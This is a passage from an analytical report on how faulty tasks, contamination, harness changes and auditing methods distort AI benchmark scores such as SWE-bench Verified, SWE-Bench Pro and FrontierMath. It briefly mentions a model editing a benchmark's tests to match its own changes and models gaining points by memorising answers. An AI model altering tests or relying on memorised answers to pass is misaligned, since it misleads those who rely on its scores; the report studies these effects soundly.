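If both models pass the same share of the faulty tasks, the left-hand side is zero and A stays ahead however many faulty tasks there are. The order can reverse when the models' scores are close and the faults affect them differently.

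Correcting the questions in Humanity's Last Exam did not change the order of the seven models on the whole test, but it raised some models' scores more than others'. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 5.6 points to 3.5, so the two would have changed places if the original lead had been under 2 points. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first.

Replacing graders and strengthening tests have also changed rankings. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Omni-MATH when Ballon and colleagues replaced the grader, and the stronger SWE-ABS tests moved the leading entry on SWE-bench Verified to fifth. Neither result contradicts Epoch's. The leading entries on SWE-bench Verified had very similar scores, while the best models on FrontierMath were often many points apart. Tier 4 has only 41 problems, so small differences in rank there don't mean much.

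A stable ranking is also poor evidence of how much models have improved. The Google system stayed ahead of GPT-5.5 on the corrected Tier 4, but its lead fell from 12.5 points to about 3. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8, because DeepSeek had passed far fewer of the faulty questions but did almost as well as Gemini once they were corrected. If the two had been an early and a late version of one model, the original benchmark would have exaggerated the improvement by almost 4 points while still ranking them correctly.

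## How audits find faulty tasks and how far their counts can be trusted

Epoch AI's estimate of the faulty share of FrontierMath rose from about 5% to 42% in 19 months because Epoch changed how it checked the same problems for faults. The most that faulty tasks could add to a rise in benchmark scores is calculated from counts like these, and every counting method finds some faults more easily than others.

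### Which tasks get checked

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had often failed and found 82 of them faulty. That is 59.4% of the audited tasks, but 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

Even 16.4% is a minimum, because it counts the 362 unaudited tasks as sound, and an audit of failures misses most tests that accept incomplete work. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro also covered only the 286 of 731 tasks that an automated filter had flagged.

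Auditors can estimate the share of faulty tasks in a whole benchmark by checking a random sample. If they draw 100 tasks at random and find 20 faulty, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 29%.

Auditors can get a better estimate by combining the two approaches. Suppose someone added a random sample of 100 of the 362 unaudited tasks to OpenAI's audit and found 6 faulty. That would suggest between 10 and 45 faulty tasks among the 362. With the 82 already known, the faulty share of the benchmark would be between 18% and 25%.

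Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* why unflagged cases need checking too. They searched for contradictory ratings in HelpSteer2, a collection of AI responses that people had graded for helpfulness. Their screening method flagged 70 pairs of similar responses with very different grades, and a language model judged 18 of them (25.7%) to be real contradictions. Of 70 random pairs that the method had not flagged, the same model judged 4 (5.7%) to be real contradictions.

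The screen was clearly better than chance, but it left about 2,540 pairs unflagged. If 5.7% of those were contradictions, that would be about 145, eight times as many as the screen found. The 5.7% rate comes from a small sample, but even the lower end of its 95% interval would mean more than 50 contradictions among the unflagged pairs.

To find weak tests, auditors also have to examine answers that passed, or write bad answers and see whether they pass. Xiao and Cai wrote a bad answer to a scheduling task from WorkArena++, an office-work benchmark. The instructions allow at most one hour between consecutive requests, but the grader allows up to 24 hours, so it accepted their schedule with a two-hour gap.

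### Expert panels

Experts on a review panel typically read a task's instructions, tests and reference solution, then decide whether the marking is fair. They often disagree, so the number of tasks counted as faulty depends on how many reviewers must object.

Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are faulty and three reviewers check them all. Each reviewer spots a faulty task 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound one 10% of the time, independently of the others. If one objection is enough to flag a task, they will flag about 40 tasks, more than half of them sound. If two reviewers must object, they will flag about 15 tasks and miss about 7 of the faulty ones.

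For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI dropped a task if even one reviewer objected to it. That rule made sense for choosing tasks, but using it to count faulty ones would greatly overstate their share in this example. Reviewers may also defer to an opinion they have already seen, so for SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI asked its engineers to judge each task before they read the automated analysis.

### Models that read the tasks

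BenchGuard, the auditing tool presented in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, uses language models to look for contradictions between the parts of a task. A model receives the instructions, the reference program, the marking script and details of the software environment. A single long prompt tells it to work out what the task requires, check the other parts against those requirements, and merge any findings that one fix would resolve. The model returns a list of suspected faults, each with evidence, a severity level and a confidence score.

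On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, this process found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed, even though nine subject experts had taken part in earlier reviews of the tasks. One task requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure, but the marking script checks for names such as "Foscarnet", so an answer that follows the instructions will fail.

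BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provided a more independent test. Experts had already revised 17 of its 50 tasks, and the BenchGuard paper divided these revisions into 24 separate issues. The best single model found 13 of them (54.2%), and five models together found 20 (83.3%). The whole audit cost $14.38, or about 29 cents a task, and took less than 12 minutes.

All five models also flagged a problem that the experts had missed. One reference program drops two samples from the data, but the instructions never mention this. People who know the reason for such a choice may not notice that the instructions leave it out.

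The $14.38 cost excludes the time people spend checking the results. The five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, and 272 did not match the experts' revisions. Reviewing those 272 took under an hour and left 24 strong candidates, which covered five separate problems. An audit can therefore report many more findings than there are faults.

The count also depends on how severe a fault must be to be included. On ProgramBench, where AI agents rebuild programs from scratch, BenchGuard reported likely faults in 45 of 200 tasks (22.5%) but high-severity ones in only 10 (5%). These results are preliminary because the benchmark's maintainers had confirmed only some of them. When studying a rise in scores, it is most useful to count the faults that can change a mark.

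BenchGuard's developers have not yet tested it on benchmarks like SWE-bench, where each task involves a whole codebase. Its success rate there could be quite different.

### Audits that run the code

Some faults are easier to find by running a task than by reading it. When BenchGuard also received programs that AI agents had written for ScienceAgentBench, along with their results, GPT-5.4 found 10 of the 12 confirmed faults, up from 7. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI let its investigating agents run the tests themselves.

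Auditors can also mark old answers again after fixing a grader. Xiao and Cai did this for 96 tax questions in LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. The grader deleted decimal points before reading a number, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713 and rejected it, although the stored answer was $259,487. Keeping the decimal point raised the pass rate on the same answers by more than 80 points for each of three models, a larger increase than the 57-point rise on SWE-Bench Pro.

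An auditor who checks only a program's final output can miss mistakes that are visible only in the calculation. In a case from DeonticBench, another tax benchmark, Alice should receive one $2,000 exemption for herself and one for her father, Bob. The reference program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, but the total is still $4,000, so the grader accepts the answer.

An auditor can sometimes detect a fault without knowing the right answer. The task in PolicyGuardBench is to judge whether an agent's actions violated a policy. In the stricter version of its test set, Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting answers. Any system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of the stored answers. The conflicts don't show which answers are wrong. The inputs may leave out something the original labelers knew, in which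 case these questions are unmarkable as written.

Xiao and Cai examined nine benchmarks and chose many of their examples because they looked suspicious. They point out that such examples therefore can't be used to estimate a benchmark's overall error rate.

### Screening a table of passes and failures

Item response theory requires only a table showing which models passed which tasks. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of results. Land and Bikel used a version in which the probability that a model passes a task is

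*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *h*)</sup>)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *h* is the task's difficulty, and *a* controls how quickly the pass rate changes as ability increases. A very weak model passes with probability *c*, and a very strong one with probability *d*.

A weak model that guesses on a question with four options passes about 25% of the time, whether or not the stored answer is correct. A strong model nearly always passes if the stored answer is correct, but if the stored answer is wrong, it chooses the right answer and fails. A question is therefore suspect when stronger models do worse on it than weaker ones.

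The formula can describe both patterns. For example, when *c* is 0.25, *a* is 2, *h* is 0 and *d* is 1, a model two standard deviations below average has a pass rate of 26%, and a model two standard deviations above average has a pass rate of 99%. Changing *d* to 0 makes those rates 25% and 0.4%.

Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flagged it if the second curve made the observed results more likely. Estimating *d* and looking for low values had two drawbacks as an alternative. Almost two thirds of the questions had an estimated *d* of practically 1, which made them hard to rank, and some questions with wrong answers had fairly high values.

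Applied to 19,164 questions and 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, the method flagged 874 questions, or about 5%. GPT-5.4 then checked the flags by reading other models' arguments for and against each stored answer. It judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those GPT-5.4 considered subjective, 95% were mislabelled.

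In one flagged question, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the task is to work out how many they eat in total in 30 days. The stored answer is 150, because the original solution effectively gave Nancy only one apple a day. The correct answer, 240, is not among the options. The mistake came from GSM8K, an older set of school mathematics problems, and was not corrected when other researchers turned that set into a multiple-choice test.

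The method can wrongly flag a question that has a tempting incorrect option, because weak models choose at random while stronger ones may all choose that option. This could explain why it flagged six questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms only because they assumed that GPQA's answers were correct.

A much simpler method, ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models rejected the stored answer, did almost as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Land and Bikel's method also needs many models. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models but only 71% with seven, slightly below the simpler method's 75%.

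The formula doesn't help when every model gets the same result, however many models there are. Land and Bikel had to leave out 27 questions that every model except the reward models had failed. They checked these by hand and judged 22 mislabelled and 5 subjective.

This is a serious limitation for coding benchmarks. A weak model will usually fail a programming task because it can't guess from four options. If the tests require an unstated function name, strong models will fail too, and the faulty task will look like a sound but very hard one. If the tests are so weak that they pass every submission, the task will look easy. Land and Bikel tested only benchmarks where models choose between given answers, so their precision figures may not apply to SWE-bench.

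### Agreement with wrong answers

Agreement with wrong stored answers can be a sign of contamination. Land and Bikel found 78% agreement in one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, compared with 38% for its peers.

The difference appeared only on benchmarks that ask which of several responses is better. On factual multiple-choice questions, the reward models did not agree with wrong answers unusually often. Skywork's developers trained this model on 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, which may overlap with the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check for overlap because the developers haven't released the training data.

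The effect on a score is similar whether the cause is overlap or training data modelled on the benchmark. If 5% of a benchmark's stored answers are wrong, a model that matches 78% of them instead of 38% gains 2 points without improving on the other questions.

### From flags to a faulty share

Some flags are false alarms, and some faulty tasks have no flag. If *f* is the share of tasks that a screen flags, the true faulty share is

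*b* = *f* × (faulty share of flagged tasks) + (1 − *f*) × (faulty share of unflagged tasks)

Suppose a screen flags 10% of a benchmark's tasks, and that 81% of the flagged tasks and 3% of the unflagged ones are faulty, the rates from Land and Bikel's study. The faulty share is then *b* = 0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.108, or 10.8%. This is close to the 10% flagged, but the screen misses a quarter of the faulty tasks. Land and Bikel's own screen flagged only 4.6% of the questions, which gives a faulty share of about 6.6%. It would have missed more than two fifths of the faulty questions.

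The 81% and 3% rates depend on how common faulty tasks are, so they don't transfer well from one benchmark to another. It is better to use the screen's sensitivity (the share of faulty tasks it flags) and specificity (the share of sound tasks it leaves unflagged). The correction is then the same one that Rogan and Gladen used for medical tests:

*b* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

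In the 10% example, sensitivity is 75% and specificity is about 97.9%. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks were faulty, the same screen would flag about 24% of tasks. Applying the formula to that 24% correctly gives 30%, while using the 81% and 3% rates would give only 22%.

The formula still needs accurate inputs. If specificity were 95% instead of 97.9%, the first benchmark's faulty share would be 7.1% instead of 10.8%. Sensitivity can also change if a benchmark has different kinds of faults, so auditors should check a sample of flagged and unflagged tasks from each new benchmark.

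### Mistakes in the audit itself

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe what went wrong in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They altered the questions in ways that should or should not affect the answers, then measured how much two small models' scores changed. They grouped their mistakes into five kinds:

| Mistake | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
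| The change never reached the model | They relabelled the answer options, but the scoring program built its questions without the new labels. | The model seems unaffected by a change it never saw. |
| The program couldn't read the answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong. | A change in answer format looks like a change in ability. |
| The scoring broke the benchmark's rules | On a test of stereotypes, the program treated the stereotyped sentence as correct. | An almost total preference for stereotypes appears as 99% accuracy. |
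| The error estimates ignored pairing | They sampled the original and altered questions separately, although each altered question had an original. | The margin of error is unreliable. |
| The measure didn't suit the benchmark | A fair model should give the same answer when a person's social group changes, but the measure rewarded a different answer. | A low result could mean a fair model or a broken benchmark. |

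The researchers introduced one of the bugs while repairing another. On a test of toxic language, their new scoring program looked for the two possible answers only among the model's 50 most likely next words or word fragments. Usually neither was there, so the program gave the same default answer each time. This made the results look perfectly stable, and the researchers found the mistake only by inspecting the underlying probabilities.

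Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a log of every error, including what readers would have seen without the repair and how much the repair changed the result. Their evidence comes from one small study of a different kind of audit, so it is weak evidence of how often counts of faulty tasks are wrong. The log would still be useful, because readers cannot detect such mistakes from a plausible final number.

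### Auditors with shared errors or an interest in the result

Language models that audit a benchmark may make the same mistakes as the models being tested. Suppose a question's stored answer is correct, but most strong models give the same wrong answer. A statistical screen will flag the question, a model acting as judge will probably accept the wrong answer too, and changing the stored answer to match will raise the strong models' scores.

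Land and Bikel partly tested for this by removing GPT-5.4, their judge, from the 114 models. The ranking of suspicious questions hardly changed, which shows that the judge's own answers did not drive it, but the other models could still share the judge's errors.

Using judges from several developers doesn't fully solve the problem either. Song and colleagues searched for wrong labels in a test set where people had chosen the better of two responses. Models trained on such preferences disagreed with the human choice in 73% to 83% of the apparent errors, and in 87% to 95% when three judges from different model families all agreed. The disagreement may mean that the people chose badly, or that the models favor the same kinds of response. A failed test run or a contradiction in the instructions is better evidence, because anyone can check it.

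The auditor's interests matter too. OpenAI's models compete on the benchmarks it audits, so it benefits if people blame the tasks for some of its models' failures. It also chose the tasks for its SWE-bench Verified audit from those o3 had failed, and selecting from the failures of another company's model might have revealed different faults. But the SWE-Bench Pro audit embarrassed OpenAI, which had to withdraw its own recommendation of that benchmark. Anthropic had the opposite interest, in defending a high score, when it argued that memorization did not explain most of its record result on SWE-bench Verified.

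These interests are a reason to check the findings, but not to dismiss them. Anyone can confirm that the pylint task never mentions `get_annotation`, but it is much harder to confirm that 82 tasks are faulty without a list of them.

### Why labels for individual tasks matter

Other researchers can use a list of faulty tasks to calculate how much scores rose on the remaining tasks, and they can correct the list when they disagree with it.

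Comparing two audits' lists of faulty tasks can help estimate how many both audits missed. Suppose one audit finds 40 faulty tasks, another finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. The second audit found 25 of the first audit's 40, or 62.5%. If the audits were independent and the second found the same share of all faulty tasks, there are about 80 in total (50 ÷ 0.625). The two lists contain 65 different tasks, so both audits missed about 15. If both tend to miss the same kinds of fault, the true number is probably higher. This calculation requires the lists themselves, because two audits that both report 20% could have flagged completely different tasks.

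Land and Bikel have published the questions they flagged as suspect. Xiao and Cai have published their corrections, separating those that let others re-mark old answers from those that require new runs.

If auditors publish detailed explanations, a model trained on them could learn exactly what an unfair test requires. For example, a note that the pylint tests import `get_annotation` would reveal the missing name. Auditors could avoid most of this risk by publishing only each task's identifier, verdict and broad category, which would still let researchers recalculate the scores.

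## What a steep score curve does and does not show

Most people who follow a benchmark see only a chart of its scores over time, without a list of its faulty tasks. Scores can rise steeply while models improve at a constant rate, even if every task is sound, so a steep stretch on the chart does not by itself show a burst of progress.

### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose the tasks in a benchmark are all about equally hard. In the simplest form of item response theory, a model passes each task with probability

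*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *h*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the model's ability and *h* is the tasks' difficulty. This is Land and Bikel's formula without the allowances for guessing and wrong stored answers. The unit of *θ* − *h* is the logit. A score's logit is the natural logarithm of its odds (passes divided by failures), so one extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Score | Points gained since the previous step |
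|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | – |
| −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |

If models gained one logit every four months, the score would rise by 25 points in the first year, 46 in the next eight months and 25 in the year after that. The models would be improving at the same rate throughout, including the eight months when the score rose fastest.

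The effect is weaker when difficulty varies. If half the tasks were two logits easier than average and half were two logits harder, each step between −3 and 3 would add 11 to 13 points, and the curve would look almost straight.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted curves of this kind to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each benchmark had its own difficulty and a slope that depended on how much its tasks varied. The leading models' estimated capability rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But individual benchmarks often went from hard to nearly solved within months. Ho and colleagues therefore warn that several benchmarks reaching their limits in quick succession can mislead people about how fast AI is improving.

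The same models are lower on the curve when the benchmark is harder. Deng and colleagues reported that top models scored about 23% on the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Under this simple logistic model, the new tasks were about two logits harder. Because 23% is near the start of the steep stretch, we would expect scores to rise fast from there even if models only kept improving at their usual rate.

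### What a ceiling does to a small rise

Near the top of the curve, a large gain in ability adds only a few points. Tasks on which correct work fails lower the score at which this happens. If OpenAI's auditors were right about the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and correct work always fails them, the curve flattens at 83.6% instead of 100%.

We calculate the logit under a ceiling by dividing the score by its distance from the ceiling and taking the logarithm of the result. The table shows this calculation for the six-month rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. Ceilings of 95% and 90% correspond to the lower and upper ends of Brand and Denain's estimate of the share of tasks that are faulty.

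| Ceiling | Sound tasks failed at 74.9% | Sound tasks failed at 80.9% | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 126 | 96 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 101 | 71 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 76 | 46 | 0.58 |
| 83.6% | 44 | 14 | 1.25 |

The later model passes 30 more tasks in every row. With no ceiling, that removes about a quarter of the failures. With a ceiling of 83.6%, it removes more than two thirds of the failures that correct work could have avoided, and the estimated gain is more than three times as large.

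These figures assume that neither model passed any faulty tasks. But the faulty tasks could also account for all 30 extra passes, so a small rise near a ceiling is consistent with either a large capability gain or none.

The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the later score. Under the 83.6% ceiling, the gain would be 0.9 logits if that score were one point lower and 1.7 if it were one point higher. The method cannot be used for Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9%, because a score above the ceiling has no logit.

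### What each explanation predicts

Separating the explanations requires more than two scores. The following patterns would help.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The newer model does better on sound tasks and on new tasks of the same kind. | Memory, if the "new" tasks were already in its training data |
| Contamination | Scores rise on old public tasks but less on new ones. | New tasks that are harder or more often faulty |
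| Corrected test | All models' scores change on the same date, including those of models that haven't changed. | A new harness introduced at the same time |
| Changed harness | The same model gets a different score on the same tasks. | Ordinary variation between runs |

Correcting a test can raise scores sharply, as it did for the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 47.3% over four attempts before experts audited the questions and grading, and 78.7% afterwards. Claude Fable 5 went from 47.0% to 75.7%. Comparing one model's old score with the other's new score would suggest about 30 points of progress between two models that were nearly tied before the audit.

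Several causes can also combine. If a developer releases a better model with a better harness just after the benchmark's makers have corrected some tasks, the chart will show only the combined effect.

### Harness, budget and tasks that never ran

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives both figures as percentage points.

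DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% with the different harness used in DeepSeek's own report, the largest gap mentioned by Brand and Denain. They found that some models often couldn't call the tools they had been given, which counted as failing the task. A later model that has learned to use those tools will score higher even if it is no better at fixing bugs.

The harness can affect how often correct work fails. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Without this instruction, a model might rename a function and update the tests to match. This could be good programming, but it would fail the benchmark's own tests, which still use the old name.

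In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, software environments and token limits for this benchmark, then re-ran key models, whose scores improved "significantly". Epoch now shows only post-upgrade results by default. A chart that mixed old and new results would show a rise in February caused by the upgrade rather than by better models.

FrontierMath has a similar break in November 2025, when Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens because more models were running out. A larger budget can therefore turn failures into passes. Epoch re-ran only some recent, high-performing models, so older models' scores still reflect the smaller budget. Part of the apparent rise between old and new models could come from the extra tokens.

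Two organisations can also report very different scores for the same model. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported over 32% for o3-mini on FrontierMath, while Epoch measured 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation, or a different set of problems. Because the problems may have differed, we can't attribute the whole gap to the harness.

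Technical failures usually matter less, but they can be serious on a small benchmark. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and these generally counted as failures. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem. If it had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%, the same as Epoch later gave Gemini 3 Pro, but this is very unlikely because it solved only one of the other 40. At that rate, the errors probably did not change its score.

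Leaving tasks out has a limited effect too. A model that scores 74.9% on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks would score between 71.5% and 76.1% on the full set, depending on how it did on the missing 23. The 16 tasks that Epoch excludes from its own runs could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

Hosting problems can affect scores much more. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through some hosting companies and below 40% through others. Epoch counted connection errors as failures in this experiment, which it normally avoids. It also found that hosts tended to run new models less reliably than established ones. A new model's early scores may therefore be too low, and they can rise as hosts fix their software, even though the model hasn't changed.

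### Rescoring only the sound tasks

The strongest check is to score the old and new models only on the tasks that an audit found sound. This requires the task labels, which OpenAI hasn't published.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to inspect 34,285 tasks across 168 benchmarks and flagged major problems in 25.7% of them. Removing problematic tasks raised models' average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and changed some rankings. They have released their labels for all the tasks.

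This suggests that the flagged tasks lowered scores, but an average across models doesn't show how much of a rise they caused or hid. The labels may also contain errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agents found 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers had independently decided to fix, and missed or only partly matched the other 7.

Removing faulty tasks can also change the average difficulty of those that remain. Suppose two models differ in ability by one logit and score 50% and 73%. If the remaining tasks are one logit easier, the scores become 73% and 88%. The rise shrinks from 23 points to 15, although the difference in ability hasn't changed. Comparing logits, or comparing scores on tasks that take programmers about the same time, avoids much of this problem.

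*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested for contamination by giving models the beginnings of code snippets from a project and counting how often they produced the unusual words that came next. Frequent success suggested that a model had trained on the project. The study then checked whether a benchmark task's original fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. For the Claude 4 models, these checks left 174 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks as probably uncontaminated.

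Restricting the comparison to uncontaminated tasks lowered a 2023 model's score by 42.5% of its original value, but a 2025 model's by only 5.2%. If scores on this benchmark had risen because models relied more on memorised fixes, we would expect newer models to lose more.

However, the uncontaminated tasks were harder. They included 25 of the 42 tasks that reviewers had expected to take one to four hours, but only 57 of the 194 expected to take less than 15 minutes. The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. Even if its pass rate at each level of difficulty had stayed the same, the harder mix would have lowered its score to 76.3%, more than half of the drop.

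Harder tasks also lower weak models' scores by a larger percentage. Making every task a quarter of a logit harder would reduce a score of 20% by almost a fifth, but a score of 79% by only about 6%. Some of the trend that Wu and colleagues found would therefore have appeared even if contamination had stayed constant. The set of uncontaminated tasks also varied by model, with only 149 for GPT-5. Their result is evidence, though not very strong, against growing contamination as the main cause of the rise.

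Even a perfect list of sound tasks can't rule out contamination, since models can remember solutions to sound tasks too.

### Running both models under one harness

The next best check is to run the old and new models with the same software, tools and budget. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) did this for WorkBench, a set of 690 simulated office tasks such as sending emails and arranging meetings. The best published score had risen from 43% for GPT-4 in March 2024 to 98% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

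The original harness searched a model's ordinary text for actions to carry out, so a formatting mistake could ruin an otherwise good attempt. Styles and Miller replaced this with the tool-calling interfaces that developers now provide. They also corrected the tasks, including some whose instructions always used "more than" even when the stored answer assumed "less than".

They then re-tested GPT-4, which scored 49% on the old tasks and 57% on the corrected ones. This lets us divide the rise of 55 points roughly into three parts:

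- About 6 points separate GPT-4's original score from its new score on the old tasks. The change of harness is the most likely cause.
- Another 8 points came from correcting the tasks.
- The remaining 41 points are the difference between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 on the corrected benchmark.

Most of the rise remains, but some of it could still come from memorisation. WorkBench's tasks and answers have been public since 2024, and Styles and Miller have no private tasks for comparison. They acknowledge that they can't separate capability gains from memorisation, and they treat the measured rise as an upper limit on real progress.

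Comparing models on one harness can still favor some of them, because models may suit different harnesses. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested models with Terminus-2, a harness that provides only a command line. It also ran three GPT-5.4 models with OpenAI's Codex and compared its results with the developers' own.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's report |
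|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads its mini version by 12 points with Terminus-2 but 4 with Codex. The rise from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 5.3 points with Terminus-2 but 1.8 points in Anthropic's reports. Because the gaps vary this much, it is better to run both models under several harnesses and see whether the rise appears in all of them.

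### Testing on new or private tasks

A model that has learned a general skill should also do better on tasks that were not available during its training. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected recent tasks in the style of SWE-bench and ran the OpenHands agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these and on SWE-bench Verified, using the same settings. The agent scored much higher on SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark.

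The agent also did better on new tasks from the projects in the original SWE-bench (22.96%) than on new tasks from other projects (18.89%), although the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. This looks like familiarity with the projects, since the fixes for the new tasks were too recent for the model to have seen in training. As with Django, some of that familiarity is useful knowledge.

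To tell whether a rise in scores between two models came from memorization, we need both models' scores on both old and new tasks. A gap between one model's scores on old and new tasks is not enough, because the other model might have the same gap, in which case the rise would be real. The new tasks must also be new to the later model, which usually has more recent training data.

The new tasks may also be harder or more often faulty. OpenAI's reviewers rejected 68.3% of the SWE-bench tasks they examined, so a collection without a similar review could easily have many faulty tasks. A lower score on the new tasks therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that the old ones were contaminated.

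Comparing several models can help detect a change in task difficulty. *SWE-rebench* (2025) compares scores on tasks created in January 2025 with scores on tasks from March and April. Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later tasks. If those tasks had simply been harder, we would expect other models' scores to have fallen too.

Another approach is to rewrite old questions. *CleanScore* (2026) wrote two new versions of each public question and checked whether the rewriting had made them harder. It counted the questions that at least two of five models answered correctly in the original but incorrectly in both new versions. There were four on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, close to the 3.4 expected by chance. There were three on ARC, a set of science questions, compared with only 0.7 expected by chance. The rewrites of those three kept the necessary information, but their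 wording was short or gave fewer clues to what the question was asking. A lower score on them could therefore come from the wording rather than from models no longer being able to rely on memorised answers.

Private tasks are useful for the same reason as new ones, and they can stay useful for longer if they stay unpublished. But outsiders can't check them for faults. Almost all of FrontierMath's problems were private, and mistakes in 42% of them went uncorrected until Epoch's own review.

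### Comparing with other measures

The weakest of these checks is whether other measures also rose. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), it covers coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agent tasks, and uses item response theory to estimate the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' ability together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150.

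Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166 in September 2026. That is 16 points above GPT-5, a gap four fifths as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index combines many benchmarks, so faults in any one of them would have little effect on it and are unlikely to explain this rise.

Faults that many benchmarks share can still distort the index. Wang and colleagues flagged major problems in every field they examined, from 13.2% of mathematics tasks to 42.2% of safety tasks. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, acknowledge that errors limit the highest possible score on some benchmarks and that such weaknesses carry over to the index. The index also uses each model's best score across settings. This reduces the effect of a poor set-up but can favour models tested more often, since the best of several noisy results tends to be higher than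 a single one.

A general index may also miss improvement in one field. On Epoch's software engineering index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164, although Astra leads the general index by 166 to 164. A model that does better on coding benchmarks than its general score predicts may be especially good at coding, or it may have seen more of those benchmarks' solutions, and the index can't show which.

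It helps to include a measure that doesn't come from the same set of benchmarks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues' combined capability scores predicted time horizons well, explaining 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Scores on SWE-bench Verified alone predicted them worse than guessing the average. Few models had both measures, so this could be partly chance, but it is a reason not to treat a rise on that benchmark as a rise in general ability.

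Ho and colleagues also looked for an acceleration in their combined scores, and found that the leading models' rate of improvement almost doubled starting in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. When they tried the same method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, they still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

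## The rise on SWE-Bench Pro from 23% to 80% in eight months

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it encouraged other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then, the best score on those tasks had risen 57 points in eight months. Faulty tasks can account for at most about 30 of those points. Some of the remaining points come from differences in how Scale AI and Anthropic ran their tests, and would have appeared even if both had tested the same model.

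### What the benchmark contains

Deng and colleagues built SWE-Bench Pro at the data company Scale AI, partly because SWE-bench Verified had many easy tasks. In 161 of its 500 tasks, the original fix changed only one or two lines. The average fix in SWE-Bench Pro changes 107 lines across four files.

Deng and colleagues also tried to keep the tasks out of training data. The 731 public tasks come from codebases with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. They hoped these licences would deter AI companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups, and the company keeps 858 more unpublished to check for overfitting later.

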